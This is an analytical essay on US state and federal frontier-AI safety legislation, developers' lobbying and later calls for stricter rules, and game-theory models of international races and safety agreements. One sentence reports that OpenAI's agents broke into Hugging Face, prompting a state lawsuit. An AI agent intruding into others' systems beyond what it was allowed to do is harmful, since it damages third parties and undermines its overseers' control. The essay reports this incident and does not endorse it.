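If a developer puts OpenAI's clause into the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow, the developer must by law keep a safeguard unless a rival releases a comparable system without one. If it then relaxes the safeguard, it must meet the four conditions. The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer relaxed the safeguard secretly or skipped the assessment. It would be much harder to show that the assessment was wrong, because the framework leaves that judgement to the developer.

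If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could let all of them relax their safeguards without breaking the law. The release might come from a foreign laboratory that the law doesn't cover.

OpenAI has avoided this outcome by writing two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework for SB 53 and a public summary of the one it keeps under the EU's code of practice, has no competitor clause. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't raise the baseline.

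The clause is in the separate Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Splitting the documents keeps competitor clauses out of the legally enforceable text, but probably also keeps out the most ambitious promises. A developer that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary framework might still violate SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

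A developer hardly needs a competitor clause, because SB 53 lets it rewrite its framework at any time. It must publish a material change within 30 days of making it, with a justification, which could be that a rival has dropped the same safeguard. A British offshore operator, by contrast, can't put a material change to its safety case into effect until the authority has accepted it.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code don't expressly ban competitor clauses, but SB 53 restricts the reasoning behind them. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore exclude information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. It could still count the risk from that information and decide to accept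 it. New York matched its definitions to California's, so the same should be true there.

European law goes further, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their own frameworks allow. Under the Act's code of practice, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and may not proceed with a model that fails them. It can do less work on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model, but the reference model must normally have been through the code's own assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it was built and protected. A careless rival's model would therefore rarely qualify. The AI Office could also challenge a criterion that accepted a risk merely because competitors were already taking it.

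## The foreign-rival argument in US state fights over frontier AI bills

Opponents of state bills on frontier AI have usually argued both that developers will leave the state and that slowing American developers will help China. Each claim weakens the other. A developer that escapes a California rule by moving to Texas is still American and is no longer slowed by the rule, so China gains only the time lost in the move. A state rule can give China a lasting advantage only if it still binds developers after they move, in which case they have no reason to leave. Both claims could still be partly true, for example if some researchers went abroad.

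### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, cause mass casualties or attack public infrastructure, and then limit the risks they found. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explains that developers would also have had to send the state their test results, and that lying about the results would have been perjury. A new Frontier Models Division would have reviewed developers' certifications and set up accreditation for auditors. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

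Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta said the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models such as its own Llama. The incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders warned that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech".

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. The bill never became law, but Chinese developers still took the lead in open models during 2025. This suggests that other factors mattered more, though it doesn't prove the bill would have been harmless.

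OpenAI wrote in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China (OpenAI 2024). The letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

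Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in California. This is a good answer to the warnings about offices and incorporation, though a developer could still have avoided the bill by giving up its Californian customers. A month earlier, Wiener had told start-up founders that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law, and that the companies had stayed. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also quotes him as replying that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

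The federal law that OpenAI wanted would have addressed the risk of developers moving to other states, but it would have helped against Chinese competition only if it was lighter or simpler than the state rules it replaced. If safety tests slow developers enough to help a rival, a federal law requiring the same tests would slow every American developer. OpenAI also argued that federal agencies have most of the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a point that doesn't depend on China.

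Legislators had softened the bill the week before. The original text would have let the state's Attorney General sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any disaster. Anthropic suggested removing that power, and the amended bill allowed a suit only after a model had caused a catastrophe, though the Attorney General could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. Anthropic had also asked Wiener to drop the Frontier Models Division. These were probably the most important changes anyone obtained, and Anthropic got them by arguing over the text, which is what Hirschman called voice. It still declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version.

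Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that Newsom objected mainly because it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings, and asked a group led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, to propose safeguards. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California.

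That last remark suggests Newsom was thinking about what the state could lose. Earlier in the year he had warned that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position". He had also heard many other objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto because open-source developers might find compliance impossible, and because the bill would duplicate federal work and add to a patchwork of rules. It didn't mention departures or China. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which made a veto politically easier. A YouGov poll that month found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, so they don't seem to have been the obstacle.

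Fear of losing the industry probably contributed to Newsom's veto, alongside real disagreement over the bill's breadth. There is much less evidence that he was worried about China.

### SB 53 passes a year later

Wiener's second attempt was narrower. He dropped SB 1047's third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says that industry lobbying weakened the law and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away.

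OpenAI and similar companies still had concerns about SB 53, but Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises its reasons. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law, but thought AI development would not wait for Washington to agree on one. It also liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements, a "trust but verify" approach recommended by the expert group Newsom had convened. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

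Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reports that technology companies kept telling politicians throughout 2025 that they might move headquarters and jobs out of California. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that includes several large technology companies, warned that over-regulation could cause companies "to expand elsewhere", a threat to divert new investment. The Chamber spent $11.48 million on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Meta spent $4.13 million, including $3.1 million paid to the Chamber, and Google spent $2.39 million. These sums cover all their lobbying, so they don't show how much anyone spent on SB 53.

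Activists thought the threats had worked. Newsom vetoed one bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the companies could rule out certain harms, and another that would have made employers tell workers about automated hiring and promotion decisions. He called both bills too broad, as he had called SB 1047. But the threats can't have determined all his decisions, because he signed the frontier AI bill in the same session.

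Governor Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed his SB 53 in September 2025. Competition from China had not weakened in between, and developers could still move to Texas, so warnings about China and departures can't by themselves explain the different outcomes. By 2025, the bill was different, a leading developer had endorsed it, and Newsom had advice from experts he had chosen. The warnings may have had their effect earlier, by persuading Wiener to write a bill that Newsom would sign.

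### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

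Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the New York bill would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Others predicted that developers would withhold their models from New York. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, answered that developers had no economic reason to give up such a large market. None of the leading American developers has its headquarters in New York, so the threat to withdraw products was more relevant there than the threat to relocate.

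Governor Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York came under at least three kinds of pressure between the legislature's vote and her signature. California had passed a weaker law, which made it easier for the industry to object to a second set of rules. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week before she signed the bill. And in November, a political committee called Leading the Future had said it would oppose the bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, in his campaign for Congress. The committee had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it claimed that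 laws like Bores's would help China win the AI race.

Copying California's definitions directly addresses the complaint about conflicting rules, but it helps US developers compete with China only to the extent that the new duties are lighter. The final text therefore looks more like a response to concerns about conflicting rules than to concerns about China, though lowering the fines and dropping the ban go well beyond making the two laws compatible. The committee's campaign started months after the legislature's original vote, so it can't explain that vote.

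In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires the independent audits that Wiener had dropped from SB 53. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so none could threaten to move its headquarters out of the state. OpenAI later included the law in its June blueprint for federal legislation.

In Utah, the main opponent was the White House. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, with an additional child-protection plan for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it failed in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state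 senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. Opposition from a president of the legislators' own party seems to have stopped the Utah bill, whereas warnings that companies would leave didn't stop California's in 2025, although bills fail in state senates for many reasons.

### Departures from California since SB 53

No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was still a San Francisco company when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) described OpenAI as a San Francisco company on 25 November. Google and Meta don't seem to have moved their headquarters.

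Elon Musk's xAI comes closest to being an exception. It started in Palo Alto and merged with SpaceX in about February 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In July 2024, Musk had announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from Hawthorne, California, to Texas. TRT World's *Elon Musk ditches California for Texas with SpaceX, X HQ shift* reports that he called a Californian law on schools and children's gender identity the "final straw". The announcement came more than a year before SB 53 became law, and Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024.

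xAI has also grown in Washington state. Sumrall reports in *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI expands to Bellevue with new office lease* that it rented a full floor near Seattle in early 2026, after Musk announced the office the previous September. The merger put a frontier developer under a parent company headquartered in Texas soon after SB 53 took effect, but there is no good evidence that the law caused the merger. The merger would also have done little to help xAI avoid the law, since SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company is.

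This record is encouraging for legislators, but it covers only eleven months under a mild law. SB 1047 might have driven out a company that tolerates SB 53. A developer could also divert investment without moving its headquarters, by hiring its next thousand researchers in Seattle or Austin instead of San Francisco, and nobody would report that as a departure. California's lack of giant data centres is weak evidence of SB 53's effects, because developers were building elsewhere for power and land well before the law.

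### The fight moves to Washington

Companies that objected to a patchwork of state laws wanted Congress to override those laws. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules in return. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, although the White House and much of the industry supported the foreign-rival argument at the time.

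President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power.

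Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, but Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law is based mostly on giving people notice, and the privacy group complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted to revise the 2024 law since he signed it.

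Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill despite similar pressure from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had asked for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the group's count of 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those totals include AI legislation of every kind, and a frontier developer faces far fewer laws about catastrophic risk.

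In March 2026 the White House published its framework for a federal AI law. David Sacks said it responded to 50 state regimes that could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", the Los Angeles Times reported. This combines the foreign-rival argument with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. It is a more coherent argument for federal preemption than OpenAI's in 2024, because fifty conflicting sets of rules could slow developers more than one national set. But it works only if the state laws conflict, and it leaves open how strict the national rules should be.

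#### From a three-year freeze to a floor

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build AI systems. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have left states free to regulate how people use those systems and, in return for the freeze, imposed stronger federal duties on developers than SB 53 does. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists audits every six months, with full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

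Obernolte's draft proposed heavier duties for the whole country than California had imposed, so he probably didn't think California's duties were handing the lead to China. The draft makes sense as an answer to the patchwork problem. Still, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill's provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The bill would have barred new state duties, including most of those HB 286 proposed in Utah, but would still have allowed state rules protecting children.

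Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace that bar with a federal minimum, so Illinois could keep its audits even if federal law required less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

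The midterm elections put Democrats in a strong position to block a bill that would wipe out state laws. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump still calls rapid AI development the key to beating China, as AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* notes. Trahan's floor would therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

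At a panel in Washington on 1 December, none of the three speakers expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of a computer trade group, warned that some services, particularly those of smaller businesses, might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. The main duties in California's and New York's frontier laws apply only to large companies, so his warning is more relevant to other state rules, such as those on age verification.

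### Developers ask for stronger laws

By late 2026 the largest developers were asking for laws they would probably have fought two years earlier. In August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

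Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws the same month. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order created no new duties, but in it Newsom asked experts to consider a shutdown requirement and independent audits, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports.

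Anthropic answered with a letter on 15 October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted independent evaluators to tell the Attorney General about dangerous models. If the Attorney General saw a near-term risk of catastrophe, the office could ask a court to stop the model's release, its internal use or further work on it. Two years earlier, Anthropic had helped remove the Attorney General's power to sue before a disaster. The letter is a large change from that position, although the new proposal has safeguards the old one lacked, since it starts with an outside review and a judge decides.

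OpenAI's letter followed on 20 October. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report that compares the two letters in detail, OpenAI supported yearly compliance audits, a duty on developers to build and use shutdown controls, and separate technical reviews when serious risks arise during training, testing or internal use. It did not support court orders. The experts Newsom had convened went further than either company on 18 November.

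| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's letter to Newsom | A court, if the state's Attorney General asks | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI's letter to Newsom | The developer, which would have a legal duty to act | A serious threat |
| Newsom's experts | State officials | Imminent danger that the developer can't or won't contain |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes |

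The last row comes from a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October, the day after Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic was therefore asking California to add evaluators while circulating a federal draft that might have undone that change. Anthropic called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought they would compete to offer the least demanding checks.

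Several things could explain the developers' change of position. They had caused serious incidents, and Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. They also had reason to shape laws that looked increasingly likely to pass. A common rule also helps a developer by binding its American competitors. The companies may still have worried about China, but they evidently no longer thought that audits and shutdown controls would make them lose the race.

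Developers would find some of the experts' other proposals harder to accept. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists state licences for auditors, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents instead of 15 days, and disclosure of how much computing power developers use to automate AI research. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also lists a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

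The claims that regulation helps Chinese rivals and drives developers out of state would be stronger against such a cap than they were against SB 53. The cap could slow research itself, and it would not apply to Chinese laboratories. A developer might also avoid it by moving the work to Texas, since California's authority over research done entirely in another state is doubtful. A federal cap would apply in Texas too, but still not to Chinese laboratories.

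According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days. Passage by then now looks unlikely. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reports that the new legislature will meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom as governor.

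## Agreements between jurisdictions to stop undercutting

The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on a rule to slow both countries' laboratories together. No court could enforce it, and either government might gain by breaking it. How long the agreement lasted would depend on what each government stood to gain from having laxer rules than the other.

### When undercutting pays and when matching pays

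Suppose a home government and a foreign government each choose strict or lax safety rules for their AI developers. The table gives the home government's payoffs in invented units that combine business, security and protection from disasters. The foreign government faces the same payoffs.

| Home rules | Foreign rules | Home payoff if undercutting pays | Home payoff if matching pays |
|---|---|---:|---:|
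| Strict | Strict | 6 | 8 |
| Strict | Lax | 1 | 1 |
| Lax | Strict | 8 | 6 |
| Lax | Lax | 3 | 3 |

If a government gains by undercutting the other, the home government does better with lax rules whatever the foreign government does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the foreign rules are strict, and 3 instead of 1 if they are lax. The same is true for the foreign government, so both choose lax rules and get 3, when they could have had 6 each with strict rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to keep strict rules won't solve it, because each government gains 2 by breaking the promise. The agreement needs enforcement, and any penalty above 2 for having lax rules would be enough.

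Two governments that deal with each other for years can sometimes penalize cheating themselves. If the home government cheats and the foreign one responds by permanently relaxing its own rules, the home government gains 2 a year until the cheating is discovered and loses 3 a year after that. If the cheating stays hidden for one year, the losses exceed the gain by the end of the second. If it stays hidden for five years, the home government gains 10, and the losses take a little over three more years to cancel that gain. Enforcement therefore depends largely on inspections that detect cheating early.

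If each government does better by matching the other's strict rules than by undercutting them, neither would want to break a working agreement. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The danger for the home government is being strict alone, which gives it a payoff of only 1. If q is the chance that the foreign government will be strict, the home government's expected payoff is 1 + 7q from strict rules and 3 + 3q from lax ones, so strict rules are better once q exceeds one half. Visits, shared test results and early warning of changes could raise q above that level even if the agreement has no penalties.

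Which column fits AI depends largely on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms always end up racing when this risk is low and pacing when it is high, where pacing means that the leader stops to let safety research catch up. At middling risk, either can happen, much as in the assurance game.

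Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and by 10% if they pace themselves to stay level with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk, both are better off pacing once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. A single firm might still gain by breaking away, so pacing may need an even higher risk to hold. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, so a government that also counted its citizens' deaths would have reason to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

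*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that if the winner gains a large enough advantage, rivals may race however terrible the shared disaster would be. Holding back doesn't protect a country from a disaster that its rival causes, so a government that also expects to be ruined by coming second may see little point in waiting. The size of the winner's advantage is therefore a key question, but nobody has measured it.

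### What makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model an AI race that one team wins permanently. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

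In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

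With μ set at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Its own capability | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A low μ also raises it, because skill then matters little and a team can win by skimping on safety. Doubling μ to 2 would reduce the risk in the first row to zero.

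Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, which seems to weaken the case for inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so a team that learns the race is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can retaliate, as governments in a lasting agreement could. Inspections could provide most of the benefit by reporting whether a developer followed the rules without revealing how advanced its models are.

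A common safety minimum would also help in the first of these races. It would subtract the same amount from every team's score, so the most capable team would still win, but with a lower chance of disaster.

### A rule that companies may prefer

Companies can sometimes earn more under a binding rule. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each pays for its own safety work.

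In the simplest version, a product's revenue equals its safety level, and each company's safety work costs the square of the safety it adds. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and no rule applies, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The developer can then skip safety work, because the specialist has to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's almost disappears. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't get this result through a private promise, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by stopping at 0.75, so they need the law to make the commitment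 binding.

These companies are partners in a supply chain and their customers pay for safety, so the model doesn't show that rival developers, let alone rival governments, would welcome a common rule. Its warning about weak rules is easier to apply across borders. A country that regulates only the local companies building products on foreign AI models may give the foreign developers a reason to do less about safety.

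### Mutual recognition of safety assessments

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts the safety assessment that a developer has passed in another country. The developer answers to its home regulator, and foreign authorities mostly check that regulator's work. Caputo and colleagues favour a network of evaluators and regulators that give one another safety assurances, but note that no country can create one alone. In a United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala suggests that, to enter a market, developers should have to keep "governance passports", which are auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model.

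Assessors also need to be checked, as national accreditation bodies already do for laboratories and certifiers in many industries. International arrangements let these bodies accept one another's work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of these arrangements as one indicator of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation on AI. Membership is a useful start, but it doesn't show that anyone in the country can test a frontier model.

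If regulators accept each other's approvals, a developer could seek approval from the most lenient one. The US Coast Guard's reliance on the Marshall Islands' certificates for the Deepwater Horizon shows how dangerous this can be. A government can reduce the danger by keeping the right to run its own spot checks, as port authorities do with foreign ships.

Many countries' rules also differ too much for easy mutual recognition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that they differ on whether reporting duties include a recipient, trigger, deadline and penalty, and on whether a bad evaluation has any consequences. Some countries ban certain practices outright, while others allow them on conditions, so an agreement drafted for one group may not work in the other. Jurisdictions can adapt, though. For example, Dubai's international financial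 centre introduced a certification framework in 2026 for prohibitions it had adopted in 2023.

Mutual recognition suits governments that already want strict rules and need to know that others have them. It does little to a government that prefers to undercut the others, beyond making its developers go through a second assessment.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which a new International AI Organization would certify countries that had put common standards into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

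In one version of such an agreement, every member would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. Data centres would have to report customers who were training frontier models and turn away those without a licence, which would make it much harder for a developer to train abroad unnoticed.

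Aviation offers a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries enforce international safety standards, and can bar the airlines of countries that don't from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues would also make a country's certification depend on its enforcing the trade limits on uncertified countries. Governments usually prefer to leave the political effort of punishing a cheat to others. This condition would make punishment the easier choice, because a government that didn't enforce the limits could lose its own certification.

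The threat works only if the members' markets are large enough. Suppose that a government with lax rules would lose 5 if every foreign market shut out its AI products, and proportionately less if only some did. Deterrence in the undercutting case requires a penalty of more than 2, so members would need more than 40% of foreign demand. If they had 60% and a member with 30% withdrew, the penalty would fall to 1.5 and the government would again gain by undercutting. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key country could set off a cascade. A group without the United States would face a worse problem from the start, because its members would have to give up most of the best models.

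Products made with an uncertified model may look the same as any others, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Each country's own regulators would inspect its most advanced developers to keep their secrets from foreign inspectors, but other countries would then have to trust those regulators. The proposal also leaves out AI that a government builds for its armed forces. If military rivalry keeps governments racing, certification would miss the most important part of the race.

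### A charge at the border

The EU's carbon border charge is milder on outsiders. Importers of steel, cement and certain other goods pay for the emissions from making them, at a price tied to what European producers pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, which gives foreign governments a reason to introduce one and collect the money themselves.

A similar AI charge would apply to foreign developers that sold services in the territory without following an equivalent safety plan. Developers whose own governments held them to such a plan would pay nothing. Tax officials could estimate sales from company accounts, but they would struggle to set the rate because safety has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever a factory emits it.

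The regulator could instead charge what the developer saved by skipping the work. The Future Society estimates that the work costs €1.4 million for a very large model, so a developer with €500 million of European sales would owe less than 0.3% of those sales. This charge would remove the price advantage, but a developer that wanted to release early would pay it. A charge based on the possible harm would be far larger and much harder to justify in a trade dispute. Neither charge would raise anything from a model that people download for free or that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

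### What governments and developers have agreed so far

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. ANI reported that his essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination on pace within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Starting with evaluators makes sense if the companies face an assurance problem, because an evaluator inside each laboratory could tell the others whether that laboratory was holding back.

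More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead. A common pace could protect those profits if it also held back smaller competitors that weren't near the frontier.

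On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may reassure the American signatories about one another, but it includes no Chinese developer.

The agreement between the American and Chinese governments is thinner still. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that Beijing's calls the subject AI.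 They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue was one part of an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the regional summit of 18–19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, the day before the summit began, officials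 still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

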